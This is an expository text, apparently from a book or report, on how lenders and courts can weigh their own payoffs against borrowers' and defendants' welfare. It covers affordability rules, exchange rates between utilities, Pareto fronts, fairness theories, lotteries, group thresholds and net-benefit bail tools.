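In ordinary lending, the bank and the borrower both lose from a default. A pawnshop may not, because it holds an item worth more than the loan. The shops in DiTraglia and colleagues' trial in Mexico City lent 70 percent of the value of gold jewelry. If the borrower defaulted, the shop kept the jewelry and any payments already made. On average, borrowers valued their jewelry at nearly twice the price of its gold. For a $70 loan on $100 of gold, the payoffs are roughly as follows, before counting what the borrower did with the money.

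| Outcome | Lender | Borrower, with jewelry valued at the gold price | Borrower, with jewelry valued at twice the gold price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repays on the last day | +$16 | −$16 | −$16 |
| Defaults without paying anything | +$30 | −$30 | −$130 |
| Defaults after paying back a third of the loan | +$54 | −$54 | −$154 |

The lender profits in every row, so it has no reason to predict who will repay, and pawnshops run no credit checks, but the borrower has a strong reason to predict it. At the trial's 44 percent default rate, and ignoring partial payments, the loan costs the borrower an average of about $22 if the collateral is valued at the gold price and $66 if it is valued at what the borrower says it is worth. For the loan to be worthwhile, the cash has to be worth at least that much more to the borrower than its face value. This is possible, since 89 percent of the borrowers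 said they were pawning because of an emergency.

The plan with monthly payments saved borrowers an average of 183 pesos, and the lender lost the same amount on each loan. Customers on this plan came back more often, but DiTraglia and colleagues estimate that the lender's profit per customer fell by 12 to 19 percent. Few borrowers ask for the plan and it reduces profit, so a lender has little reason to offer it.

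Borrowers who were certain they would get their jewelry back seem to have gained the most. Among people who would not have chosen the plan, it saved an average of 216 pesos for those who were certain and 46 for the others. A possible reason is that the shop can collect the late fee only from people who eventually repay. Someone who feels sure of repaying therefore pays on time to avoid the fee, while someone who expects to default can ignore it. But the difference in savings was not statistically significant, so a pawnshop could not rely on asking borrowers how confident they are to decide who should get the plan.

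A borrower can also save money without being better off, since the money for an early payment may have been needed for medicine. When DiTraglia and colleagues counted interest on the early payments as a cost to the borrower, at the loan's own rate, the average saving fell to 107 pesos. For a borrower who ignores the monthly dates and repays at the end, those dates only add a fee.

### Profit as a guide to the borrower's benefit

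The trials show that a loan can be profitable for the lender but harmful to the borrower, or the reverse. Pawnshops profit from some loans that harm the borrower, and payday lenders probably do too. Ordinary lenders refuse some people who would benefit, often because the loan would lose money, as with the earlier applicant who had an 88 percent chance of repaying. A lender can correct some of its refusals in its own interest, but it would have to give up profit to stop making the harmful loans.

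The South African lender was rejecting people it could have lent to at a profit. It earned 47 cents of interest per dollar on a repaid loan, so it would break even at a 68 percent repayment rate even if defaulters paid back nothing. The borrowers it normally rejected had a repayment rate of 71.5 percent, and Karlan and Zinman estimate that the lender earned about $32 on each of these loans. Its loan officers still turned down almost half of the applicants the computer had selected for approval. The officers had financial reasons to avoid risk and were not paid for helping borrowers keep their jobs.

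A low default rate doesn't show that borrowers are better off either, because people can repay one loan by taking another. Nielsen and colleagues recommend that lenders also track how often borrowers renew their loans, how much of their income goes to debt, and how the amount they borrow changes from one loan to the next. These figures don't measure welfare directly, but a borrower who renews the same loan six times is more likely to be in trouble than one who takes out a larger loan after a good harvest, even if both have perfect repayment records.

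### Creditworthiness and affordability rules

Some laws require lenders to consider the borrower's interests. The European Union's new Consumer Credit Directive, Directive 2023/2225, includes such a rule, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026. Article 18 requires the lender to assess an applicant's creditworthiness "in the interest of the consumer", to prevent irresponsible lending and excessive debt. The lender may grant the loan only if the assessment indicates that the applicant is likely to meet the contract's obligations.

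The assessment must use relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial circumstances, in proportion to the size and risk of the loan. A score based only on past repayment would therefore not be enough. Lenders may not use sensitive data, such as health records, or information from social networks in the assessment. If the lender uses automated processing, the applicant can ask for an explanation and for a person to review the decision.

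The UK's Financial Conduct Authority makes the distinction more explicit. Its consumer credit rules separate credit risk, the risk to the lender that the customer will not repay on time, from affordability risk, the risk to the customer of not being able to repay without hardship. The lender has to consider whether the customer can repay without borrowing more, missing other payments they owe, or significantly harming their finances. For example, someone who always repays by taking out payday loans is a good credit risk but fails the affordability test.

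A model that predicts default cannot identify borrowers who repay but suffer hardship. To predict that hardship, the lender needs past data on it, such as later borrowing and missed rent. Loan records usually contain only the payments on the loan. Bank account data could fill part of the gap, but a family that repays by eating less may just look careful with money.

Both sets of rules leave important thresholds undefined. The directive gives no probability at which repayment becomes "likely". A lender that took "likely" to mean a chance above 50 percent could accept people like the extra borrowers in South Africa, but a lender that required a 90 percent chance would refuse them. The UK rules set no general figure for how large an adverse effect must be to count as significant.

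Both rules cover the payoff table's harm from accepting an applicant, but neither requires the lender to estimate the harm from refusing one. This can matter even for the affordability test. For the earlier applicant who needs a car repair to keep her job, the loan affects whether she will have the income to repay it. A lender that looks only at her current budget may refuse her because she has little to spare, and she then loses her wages. Nielsen and colleagues advise regulators to treat irregular income and frequent emergencies as reasons to adjust the loan, for example by matching payment dates to when the borrower gets paid, rather than to exclude the borrower.

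## Combine the two utilities in one decision rule

A bank or court that has worked out its own payoffs and those of the applicant or defendant still needs a rule for cases where they conflict. It can add the two together, with a weight on each. It can pursue one and limit how far the other may fall. Or it can work out what each possible rule would bring to both sides and let people choose.

### Add them at an exchange rate

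Take a loan of 1,000 marks at 10 percent interest. The bank earns 100 marks if the applicant repays and loses 1,000 otherwise, so lending is worth 1,100p − 1,000 marks on average, where p is the probability of repayment. By the loan table from Hertweck and colleagues, the loan leaves the applicant 16p − 5 points better off than a refusal. Let k be the exchange rate, the number of marks the bank will give up for one point of the applicant's utility. The bank lends when

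1,100p − 1,000 + k × (16p − 5) > 0,

which rearranges to

p > (1,000 + 5k) / (1,100 + 16k).

| k, in marks per point | Lend above | Bank's average loss on a borderline applicant | Implied value of a repaid loan, compared with a refusal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.91 | 0 marks | 0 marks |
| 10 | 0.83 | 83 marks | 110 marks |
| 50 | 0.66 | 276 marks | 550 marks |
| 100 | 0.56 | 389 marks | 1,100 marks |

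As k grows, the threshold falls toward 0.31, the applicant's own break-even point. Readers can use the last column to check whether a rate is sensible. At k = 100, getting the loan is worth 1,100 marks to someone who repays it, more than the loan itself. That could be true of a woman who will lose her job unless she repairs her car, but it is hard to believe of the average borrower.

The threshold also depends on the size of the loan, because the table gives the same points for any amount. At k = 10, the threshold is 0.56 for a loan of 100 marks, 0.83 for 1,000 marks and 0.90 for 10,000 marks. Making the points proportional to the loan would remove this effect, but it may not be right either, since larger first loans did not improve borrowers' wellbeing in the Nigerian trial. A bank that lends very different amounts probably needs several tables.

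*Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (2020) studies rules of this kind, which predict profit and welfare separately for each person and then take a weighted sum of the two scores. It shows that the loss from imperfect predictions is at most a weighted sum of the errors in the two scores. If the estimate of an applicant's gain is 2 points too high, it adds 20 marks to the total at k = 10 and 200 marks at k = 100. So the more weight a bank gives to its applicants' utility, the more its decisions depend on its estimates of that utility, which are usually worse than its estimates of profit.

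### Limit what one side can lose

*Setting the threshold for bail decisions*, a post on a criminologist's blog, compares a cost-benefit threshold with a cap on crime. In its example, a crime costs society $10,000 and 90 days of detention cost $4,700, so a court should detain anyone with more than a 47 percent risk of a new crime. The post acknowledges that this leaves out the harm to the defendant. A court that follows this rule might also release so many people that the public finds the total number of new crimes unacceptable. It could instead cap that total and detain people, starting with the riskiest, until the expected number of crimes by everyone else is below the cap.

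The post tries this on just under 3,000 of the Florida defendants with COMPAS scores. Releasing them all would lead to about 1,200 expected crimes. To reduce that to 200, the court would have to detain everyone with a risk above 36 percent, about 1,500 people. The post warns that its model overestimates the risk in this sample.

A cap implies an exchange rate even if nobody states one. The last person detained under this cap has a 36 percent risk, so if a crime does $10,000 of harm, detaining them prevents $3,600 of expected harm. If detention costs $4,700, that exceeds the harm prevented, even before counting the defendant's suffering. Someone who sees this might raise the cap or decide that a crime does more than $10,000 of harm.

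A cap, unlike a fixed exchange rate, also makes one defendant's liberty depend on who else the police have arrested. Suppose five defendants have risks of 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, and the court accepts one expected crime. It detains only the first. If the police then bring in a sixth person with a 35 percent risk, the court has to detain the second defendant as well, although nothing about that defendant has changed.

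Limits can protect the subject too. Under the UK's affordability test, for example, a lender may seek profit only from loans that customers can repay without hardship. In lending, a limit on unfairness and a weight on welfare can produce the same decisions. *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* shows that each level of the limit corresponds to a particular weight.

### Choose from a Pareto front

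Suppose six people apply for the 1,000-mark loan, with repayment probabilities of 98, 95, 92, 88, 80 and 60 percent. The bank can lend to the safest applicant only, to the safest two, and so on.

| Number of loans | Bank's expected profit, in marks | Applicants' total gain, in points | Marks given up per point gained by the last applicant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 78 | 10.7 | None |
| 2 | 123 | 20.9 | None |
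| 3 | 135 | 30.6 | None |
| 4 | 103 | 39.7 | 3.5 |
| 5 | −17 | 47.5 | 15.4 |
| 6 | −357 | 52.1 | 73.9 |

Making one or two loans is a mistake at any exchange rate, because making three is better for both sides. The other four options form the Pareto front, the options where neither side can gain unless the other loses. A bank with an exchange rate of 10 makes four loans, and so does a bank that only insists on not losing money overall. At a rate of 50 the bank makes five loans, and at 100 it makes all six.

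The front is useful because nobody has to choose k in advance. Few people can say how many marks a point of utility is worth, but a loan committee can probably say whether it would give up 32 marks of profit to give the fourth applicant a loan.

### Work backward from an existing rule

The same formula gives the exchange rate that an existing threshold implies. If a bank refuses everyone below t, then

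k = (1,000 − 1,100t) / (16t − 5).

A threshold of 0.80 implies about 15 marks per point. A threshold of 0.95 implies −4.4 marks per point, as if the bank would pay to make applicants worse off. More likely, the bank has costs that the payoff table leaves out, such as staff time, or its loan officers dislike risk, as they did at the South African lender that turned down profitable customers.

For detention, let w again be the weight on the defendant's loss D, and H the harm of the crime. Ignoring the cost of the jail, detaining someone with risk q makes sense only if q × H is at least w × D, so

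w ≤ q × H / D.

If a court detains people for a month at a 2.5 percent risk, and that month is as bad as the crime, w can be at most 0.025, the one-fortieth calculated earlier. If the survey respondents overstated the harm of jail threefold, the limit rises to about one-thirteenth. Including the cost of the jail lowers it again.

A policy may put one person ahead of another because that person benefits more or because policymakers care more about them. *What Do Policies Value?* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) separates these two reasons by first estimating how much each person benefits from a program. The researchers then look for the weights on different people and outcomes that best explain whom the program put first. For example, if a program gives equal priority to a household that would gain 12 units and one that would gain 10, a unit of gain for the first household has 83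 percent of the weight of a unit for the second.

They applied the method to PROGRESA, a Mexican program that gave cash to poor families. The program ranked indigenous households higher than others, but these households also benefited so much more that the ranking implied a lower weight on their welfare.

An auditor could do the same for bail by estimating how much each defendant loses in jail and comparing that with judges' decisions. The resulting weights would fit the decisions but might not match any judge's opinion. A judge who doesn't know that some defendants will lose their jobs if detained may release them less often than their losses would justify, and the auditor would calculate the same weights if the judge knew but cared less about them.

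### Decide how to share the benefit

The totals so far ignore who gets the benefit. Rosenfeld and Xu point out that this too is a statement about how value should be distributed. Hertweck and colleagues list four alternatives from political philosophy, which they apply to the average utility of each group:

- Egalitarianism makes the groups as equal as possible.
- Maximin makes the worst-off group as well off as possible. It is associated with the philosopher John Rawls.
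- Prioritarianism maximizes a total in which utility counts for more the worse off a group is.
- Sufficientarianism brings every group up to a minimum level.

These can all disagree. Suppose a bank has equal numbers of male and female applicants and four possible lending rules.

| Rule | Men's average utility | Women's average utility | Best if the goal is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 2 | The largest total |
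| B | 7 | 4 | Priority, with women's utility counted double |
| C | 5 | 4.5 | The best result for the worst-off group |
| D | 3.5 | 3.5 | Equality |

If 3 points are enough, sufficientarianism rules out A but does not rank the others. Prioritarianism switches from B to C once women's utility counts more than four times as much as men's. Maximin is the extreme case in which that weight is infinite.

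Rule D illustrates the usual objection to strict equality, which philosophers call leveling down. Both groups do worse under D than under B or C, and it is hard to see whom that helps. Someone who values equality can still accept this as a reason to limit how far to pursue it.

Some theories don't fit this scheme. Robert Nozick, for instance, judged a distribution by whether people fairly acquired what they have, so no pattern of utilities could show that it was just.

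### Six questions and a German dataset

Hertweck and colleagues turn these choices into six questions for the institution and representatives of the people it decides about. They illustrate the process with German credit records and a hypothetical bank.

| Question | Answer in the example |
| --- | --- |
| How do we measure the decision-maker's utility? | Profit, with 10 percent interest and total loss on default |
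| How do we measure the subjects' utility? | The loan table with +10, −5, −1 and 0 |
| Which groups does the system affect unequally because of who they are? | Women and men |
| Who has an equal claim to benefit? | People who would repay |
| What is a just distribution? | The worst-off group should do as well as possible |
| How much profit should the bank give up for fairness? | The two sides choose from the Pareto front |

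They trained a model to predict repayment and tested about 40,000 pairs of thresholds, one for women and one for men. For each pair they calculated the bank's profit per customer and a fairness score, which is the average utility of women who would repay or of men who would repay, whichever is lower. The resulting Pareto front has 35 points, numbered from 0 to 34.

At point 0 the bank earns the most and women do worse than men. At point 34 everyone who would repay gets a loan, so both groups average the full 10 points, but the bank loses money, as it does at most points on the front. Among the profitable rules, Hertweck and colleagues suggest that the two sides might settle on points 3 to 5. Moving from there to point 2 would add a little profit but make the outcome much less fair. They say they have no theory for this last choice. The front only helps people avoid rules that are needlessly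 bad for one side. Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues also published their code, so anyone can change the fairness criterion or the data and redraw the front.

The answer to the fourth question has a large effect here. Because only people who would repay have a claim, the fairness score excludes the −5 for default. A bank that lent to everyone would get the maximum score even if a third of its customers ended up in debt they couldn't pay. If all applicants had a claim, and 70 percent would repay, lending to everyone would give them an average of 5.5 points, compared with 7 for lending only to those who would repay.

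### Fairness to groups and to individuals

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi revised part of this framework in *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024). Theories of justice are mostly about individuals, and Hertweck and colleagues argue that replacing each individual with a group average can give absurd results. Suppose people need 5 units of something to survive. In one group, 95 percent have 5.1 units and the rest have none, so the average is about 4.8. In another, 95 percent have 4.9 units and the rest have 20, so the average is about 5.7. Only the second group has enough on average, although nearly everyone in it would die.

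Maximin has a similar problem. If the worst-off people belong to a group that is well off on average, a rule that helps the group with the lowest average gives them no weight. The 2023 lending example used group averages in this way.

They propose two tests. The first is whether individuals get roughly what they should under the chosen theory. For maximin, one could look at the average utility of the worst-off 5 percent. Since no real system does this perfectly, the second test is whether the failures harm one group more, for instance whether the worst-off 5 percent of women do worse than the worst-off 5 percent of men. A bank that decided every loan by tossing a coin would pass the second test but fail the first. A teacher who gives a C to the few students from one minority and a B to everyone else, when all deserve a B, might pass the first but fail the second.

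To apply the first test to the loan table, a bank must decide who has a claim, because that determines whether concern for the worst-off should make it stricter or more lenient. If every applicant has a claim, the worst-off are the borrowers who default, at −5, and helping them means lending less. If only people who would repay have a claim, the worst-off are those whom the bank refuses, at −1, and helping them means lending more.

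One can also measure fairness between individuals rather than groups. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues, 2018) starts from Rawls's idea that people should choose rules without knowing what position they will occupy. Someone who dislikes risk and might turn out to be any of the applicants would accept a somewhat lower average benefit in exchange for less inequality. Welfare economists have standard formulas for this, such as adding up the square roots of people's benefits. Under that formula, benefits of 9 and 1 are as good as 4 and 4, because the square roots of each pair add up to 4, although the first pair has the higher average.

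The mathematical form of Heidari and colleagues' measures lets developers require a minimum level of welfare while training many common models. In the researchers' experiments, this often limited inequality between individuals too, and it involved trade-offs with accuracy and other fairness measures. But the baseline matters more here than for a simple threshold. Adding 5 to every benefit turns 9 and 1 into 14 and 6, and 4 and 4 into 9 and 9. The square roots now add up to about 6.2 and 6, so the unequal pair ranks higher. The loan table needs some such shift because −5 has no real square root.

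### What each kind of fairness costs the bank

Gupta and colleagues calculated Pareto fronts for the German credit data under two of these theories. With separate thresholds for women and men, the bank could serve the worst-off group well and keep about 98 percent of its maximum utility, but complete equality between the groups left it with less than 75 percent. With one threshold for everybody, the bank could not get close to equality without a large loss of utility.

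The two percentages aren't quite comparable. Equality has a natural end point, a gap of zero, while the worst-off group's utility can keep rising as the bank lends to more people and loses more money. The 98 percent therefore describes a good compromise, while the 75 percent describes full equality. Still, the comparison is a reason to draw the front before writing a fairness requirement into policy, since full equality might cost the bank more than it expects.

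They also tested rules that leave some decisions to chance. Under these rules, the probability of getting a loan rises smoothly with the predicted probability of repayment p:

chance of approval = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(p − γ))).

Here γ is the repayment probability at which an applicant has an even chance of getting a loan, and β controls how much luck matters. With γ at 0.83 and β at 20, an applicant with a 93 percent chance of repaying gets a loan 88 percent of the time, and one with a 73 percent chance gets it 12 percent of the time. As β grows, the rule approaches an ordinary threshold.

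To compare families of rules, Gupta and colleagues measured how much of the area between the worst and the best possible results each family's front covers. A score of 1 would mean that hardly any trade-off remains. These are the scores on new data when the goal is equality between groups:

| Dataset | One threshold | One lottery rule | Separate thresholds | Separate lottery rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
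| German Credit | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Home Credit | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Synthetic credit | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Synthetic hiring | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Sepsis patients | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Separate rules for each group help far more than lotteries do. Lotteries still make a clear difference in several rows, though not all of it holds up on new data. For a shared rule in the German data, they raised the score from 0.18 to 0.35 on the training data, but most of that improvement disappeared on new data. When the goal was to help the worst-off group, lotteries changed the scores on new data by at most 0.02.

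### When a lottery does better

A lottery between two rules produces the average of their results. Suppose one rule earns the bank 100 marks per customer with a gap of 4 points between the groups, and another earns 40 marks with no gap. If the bank tosses a coin for each applicant to decide which rule applies, it earns 70 marks per customer on average, with a gap of 2. The bank should do this if the best fixed rule with a gap of 2 earns only 60 marks, but not if that rule earns 80.

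Gupta and colleagues prove that, if the goal is equality, lotteries help when the decision-maker gains much more from a good acceptance than it loses from a bad one. If the goal is to help the worst-off group, the decision-maker's interests must also conflict with those of at least one group. In a test on synthetic credit data, they found no improvement from lotteries when the gain was no larger than the loss. In our example of a 1,000-mark loan, the bank stands to gain 100 marks or lose 1,000, so a lender with similar payoffs should not assume that a lottery will help.

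A decision maker who maximizes a simple weighted sum never needs a lottery, because each applicant has a combined value above or below zero and a fixed threshold decides every case correctly. Lotteries become useful when the decisions must also meet another requirement, such as equality between groups or a budget. In the example with six applicants, a bank that has to break even on average could make four loans and give the fifth applicant an 86 percent chance of a loan.

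A lottery can give two people with the same record different decisions, which is an obvious objection to it. A threshold is also arbitrary, because it can give opposite decisions to people with predicted probabilities of 0.831 and 0.829, even though the model is not that precise. A smooth lottery gives these two people almost the same chance. Institutions already draw lots to break ties, and many people accept that when the claims are about equal. They may be less willing to accept it when an applicant with a 93 percent chance of repaying loses a draw that someone with a 73 percent chance wins.

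The draw also has practical problems. A refused applicant could reapply until they win, so the bank would have to hold each applicant to the result of their first draw. Somebody would also have to check that loan officers don't repeat draws for their friends.

Random draws are much harder to justify in bail decisions. In American federal courts, a judge who wants to detain a defendant as dangerous needs clear and convincing evidence that no conditions of release would keep other people safe, and losing a draw provides no such evidence. A court might use a draw to allocate scarce places in a support program, but it could hardly use one to decide who goes to jail. American lenders face a weaker version of the problem, because they must give refused applicants specific reasons.

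### Separate thresholds for different groups

Separate thresholds improve the scores so much because groups differ in their predicted risks and in how much a decision helps or harms them. Gupta and colleagues think an improvement this large may justify a careful discussion about collecting and using data on sex or race. They leave the legal questions mostly open.

US law is a serious obstacle to using different thresholds for different groups. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex, so a bank that openly used a lower threshold for women would risk a lawsuit from the men it refused. For bail, Corbett-Davies and colleagues expected race-specific thresholds to face the strictest constitutional review.

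The moral objection to group thresholds is that group membership is a crude substitute for how much each applicant would gain. If women on average gain more from a loan, a lower threshold for all women helps a rich woman who barely needs the money and does nothing for a poor man who needs it. A threshold based on each applicant's own expected gain would avoid this and would not use sex as a criterion. But it might leave a gap between the groups, which would not satisfy someone who thinks that gap is unjust in itself.

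One of the best rules for the German data combined both devices, with an almost fixed threshold for one sex and a lottery for the other. This is probably the hardest rule to defend to an applicant, since their sex would determine whether luck played a part in their case. Gupta and colleagues suggest shared lotteries as a compromise because they can reduce inequality without using group membership, but the benefit was small for the German data.

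### The argument for a weighted sum

John Harsanyi's theorem, discussed earlier as an answer to the problem of comparing people, also supports combining their utilities in a weighted sum. That sum follows from the axioms of expected utility and the premise that society should be indifferent between two risky options whenever every individual is.

Kinney (2025), in *Aggregating Concepts of Fairness and Accuracy in Prediction Algorithms*, uses the theorem to argue for weighted sums of fairness and accuracy metrics. He imagines, for each metric, a person who cares only about that metric. If all these people are indifferent between two gambles over the metrics, then someone who cares about all the metrics should be indifferent too, which implies that the overall score is a weighted sum. People can still argue about the weights and how much a given improvement in a metric is worth, but he thinks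 they should stop arguing about whether to use a weighted sum.

He illustrates this with COMPAS. One can score its accuracy at −0.459 and its fairness at −0.145, where zero would be perfect. Suppose a rival model scored −0.50 for accuracy and −0.05 for fairness. With equal weights, the rival would be better, with a total of −0.55 compared with about −0.60 for COMPAS. If accuracy counted three times as much as fairness, COMPAS would be slightly better.

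Suppose one policy gives each of two people 5 units of utility. Another uses a coin toss to give one of them 10 and the other nothing. Before the toss, each person expects 5 units under either policy and is indifferent, so Harsanyi's premise requires society to be indifferent too. But under the second policy, one person is certain to end up with nothing. Anyone who puts the worst-off person first, or cares about equality of outcomes, will prefer the first policy and must therefore reject the premise.

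The economist Marc Fleurbaey and the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve object to it on these grounds, because they think what matters is how people fare once the uncertainty is over. Kinney concedes that the objection is powerful when the utilities are the wellbeing of real people, who can't make up for one another's losses. He answers that his imaginary people represent metrics, and nobody is wronged if a metric does badly.

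This is a good defense of his own use of the theorem, but it doesn't help with bail or lending, where the subject's utility belongs to an actual defendant or borrower. A weighted sum needs a different defense there. One is that a court makes thousands of decisions, so its policy is a gamble that every member of the public takes part in, and each would want the best average result. This argument is more convincing for a small loan than for a year in jail, and it wrongly assumes that everyone has a similar chance of being the defendant.

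The economist John Weymark showed that a weighted sum is not the only possibility if Harsanyi's indifference premise is replaced with one under which society only has to prefer an option when every individual strictly prefers it. Harsanyi's premise also allows negative weights, so a court that counted a defendant's suffering as a benefit would satisfy it. Ruling out negative weights requires the further assumption that making someone better off and nobody worse off is an improvement.

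In practice, the two sides can often agree on a compromise. A court could use a weighted sum for most cases and limit how much any one defendant may lose. This rule violates Harsanyi's premise when the limit applies, but people who share Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's worry would say the rule should violate it in those cases.

### Put the weights in the threshold or in the model

Developers can apply the exchange rate k when they train the model, or the bank can apply it afterward, when it sets its threshold. Gans argues for the second option because training on weighted mistakes can blur real differences in risk. That argument is stronger when the subject's utility counts, because people are unlikely to agree on k or leave it unchanged for long.

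Suppose half of a bank's applicants have a 90 percent chance of repaying and half have a 70 percent chance. At k = 10 the threshold is 0.83, so the bank lends to the first half, with an average combined benefit of 84 marks per loan. Now suppose that, after weighted training, the model can only sort applicants into one group with an 82 percent chance and another with a 78 percent chance. Neither group reaches the threshold, so the bank gives up loans that would have helped both sides. Changing the threshold can't separate the original halves. If the model can still distinguish them, moving to k = 50 only requires lowering the threshold to 0.66, at which both halves get loans.

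Gans cites David Autor and colleagues (2025), who found that in practice, models trained on a weighted objective could do worse, even by that objective, than models trained on plain probabilities with the weights applied later.

People may use probabilities badly, which is the case for putting preferences into the model. Gans describes a study in which radiologists saw AI estimates of the chance of disease and were told that the estimates were well calibrated. Many still overrode confident predictions with less accurate judgments of their own. The researchers recommended giving many cases either to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone. Gans models this by assuming that predictions containing more information take more effort to attend to. If the effort is great enough, a cruder score that already reflects the preferences can lead to better decisions than a precise probability that people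 ignore or misuse.

But Gans's model assumes that users must either accept the tool's output unchanged or ignore it, whereas a court system can change what its judges see. It can keep a model that estimates plain probabilities, apply the agreed exchange rate in a separate step, and show the judge a recommendation with the reasons for it, so the judge doesn't have to do the arithmetic. New Jersey's recommendations already work roughly this way, though judges do not always follow them.

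## Allow for unequal harm and for milder decisions

Two weeks in jail can make one defendant lose a job and an apartment, while another loses nothing that a court could measure. A decision rule that puts the average loss in every defendant's payoff table leaves out this difference. To account for it, a court has to predict how detention would affect each person. The court can also consider less harmful decisions, such as releasing the defendant and sending a text message about the next court date.

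### A tool that predicts harm

The "net-benefit" tool that Yang proposes would estimate the risk of a missed court date or a new crime, as existing tools do. It would also estimate the chance that detention leads to a wrongful conviction, the loss of a home, trouble finding formal work, or later crime. In its simplest form, the calculation would be

net benefit of detention = harm prevented − cost of jail − harm done by detention.

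The tool would recommend detention when the result is positive and release when it is negative, but the judge would still decide. Yang suggests judges might welcome such advice because it gives them some protection from public criticism, but wants courts to run pilot programs before using the tool widely.

Courts already record new arrests and missed court dates. To estimate harm to defendants, they would also have to track defendants' jobs and housing. Some likely predictors of harm are known. As noted earlier, detention seems to do more harm to people with jobs or short criminal records. Yang and coauthors also found larger losses of formal work among people charged with misdemeanors. Researchers who compared wrongful convictions with near misses found ten predictors of wrongful conviction, including youth, a criminal record and a weak prosecution case. A criminal record might therefore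 lower the predicted harm to a defendant's work but raise the predicted risk of a wrongful conviction.

Wrongful conviction is the hardest of these harms to predict, because court records don't show which convictions are wrong. Detention leads to more guilty pleas, but nobody knows how many of the extra pleas come from innocent people. Later crime is also hard to predict. Dobbie, Goldin and Yang found that detention has no net effect on future crime on average, so the tool would need to find the people for whom it does have one.

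### Risk among the released, harm among the detained

A court can observe how defendants behave on release only if it releases them, and how jail affects people only if it jails them. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) says it arises because the data come from the same decisions that someone is trying to improve.

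Steging and Zbiegień (2026), in *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions*, studied the problem in risk prediction. They trained models on 90,732 Pennsylvania cases to predict missed court dates. Defendants who were denied bail almost never missed court, but only because they were in jail, so the researchers compared five ways to handle their cases.

| Method | What it assumes |
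| --- | --- |
| Keep the record that they came to court | They would have come if released |
| Record them as having missed court | They would not have come if released |
| Leave them out | Judges detained people at random |
| Leave them out, but give more weight to released defendants who resemble them | The records include everything that influenced the judges |
| Copy the outcomes of the most similar released defendants | The records show who is similar in the ways that matter |

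No data can confirm any of these assumptions, and the choice of method sometimes affected the predictions more than the choice of model.

One can at least put limits on the missing outcomes. Suppose a court releases 700 of 1,000 defendants and 105 of them miss court. If the court had released everyone, between 105 and 405 would have missed court, depending on how many of the 300 in jail would have done so. If a lenient judge with the same mix of cases releases 950 of 1,000 and 152 miss court, the range narrows to between 152 and 202. *Evaluating Counterfactual Policies Using Instruments* (2025) uses differences between judges in New York City to set limits of this kind. The true rate for all defendants is probably higher than the rate among those released because, as *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) points out, judges try to detain the most dangerous people.

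For harm, Yang suggests making predictions from the records of detained defendants. But their later fate is not the same as the effect of detention, which is the difference between what happens to them after jail and what would have happened if the court had released them. Suppose the true figures were these:

| | Out of work a year later if detained | Out of work a year later if released | Effect of detention |
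| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Had a job when arrested | 50% | 20% | +30 points |
| Had no job when arrested | 90% | 88% | +2 points |

A tool trained only on detainees would rate jail as more harmful to the second group, although nearly all of them would have been out of work anyway. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar mismatch in an American program that required unemployed people to attend job services if a model predicted a long stay on benefits. The predictions were generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

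To estimate the effect of detention, researchers have to compare detained people with similar people who went free. This works only if both groups include every kind of defendant and the records include every factor that affects both the judge's decision and what happens later. Suppose judges tend to release defendants whose employers come to court to vouch for them, and the records don't show this. The employed defendants who go to jail would then have less secure jobs than those who go free, and the comparison would overstate how many people lose their jobs because of detention.

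Random assignment of judges avoids that bias, but it gives an average effect for what Dobbie and Yang call "marginal" defendants, the ones on whom judges disagree. The tool needs separate estimates for different kinds of defendants, which takes a lot of data. The New York City Criminal Justice Agency's *Collateral Consequences Results Summary Brief* reports on interviews about work, housing and family after an arrest, but only 113 of the participants had been detained. With 113 people, an estimate that half of them lost something could be off by about 9 percentage points in either direction, and with a quarter as many people, by about 18. The interviews also took place about 15 days after release on average, too soon to show lasting unemployment.

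### People with more to lose

Even a perfect tool would face a moral objection. Two men might each have a 30 percent risk of committing a crime that does $40,000 of harm, so detaining either for two weeks would prevent $12,000 of expected harm. The first man has a job and an apartment, and the second has neither.

| | Job and apartment | Neither |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lost liberty | $2,000 | $2,000 |
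| Cost of jail | $300 | $300 |
| Lost job (40% chance, valued at $25,000) | $10,000 | 0 |
| Lost home (10% chance, valued at $15,000) | $1,500 | 0 |
| Total cost of detention | $13,800 | $2,300 |
| Net benefit of detention | −$1,800 | +$9,700 |
| Detain above a risk of | 34.5% | 5.8% |

The tool releases the first man and jails the second, although they are equally dangerous. The second man goes to jail because he is poor, and jailing people for being poor is the main complaint about cash bail. If he lost his last job because of an earlier detention, that detention has made this one more likely. Jobs and homes are also unevenly distributed by race, so the tool could widen racial gaps in detention. Yang notes that the PSA leaves out education, socioeconomic status and neighborhood, among other potentially discriminatory factors. A net-benefit tool would use some of this information.

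Yang calls this an important concern and offers several replies. The tool could predict job loss but ignore how much the job pays, or the law could cap how much lost income counts. Judges may already consider jobs and housing, in which case a tool based on evidence might treat people more equally than they do. Yang regards the effect on inequality as a question for research.

Ignoring pay would protect a cleaner from being treated worse than a lawyer, but it would not help someone without a job. It may also change few decisions, since Yang reports that the average defendant earned less than $7,000 before arrest. Capping the value of a lost job would do more. With a cap of $5,000, the first man's threshold would fall to 14.5 percent, and the court would detain both men. But if both had a 10 percent risk, it would still release the first and detain the second.

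The second man's zeros may also be wrong. Yang quotes a bail lawyer whose clients in shelters lose their places if they miss a curfew. If detention gave the second man a 60 percent chance of losing a shelter place, and that loss also counted for $15,000, his threshold would rise to about 28 percent. A tool that relies on tax records would miss this loss, along with informal jobs and interrupted medical treatment. Better data on harms to poor people would weaken the objection but not remove it.

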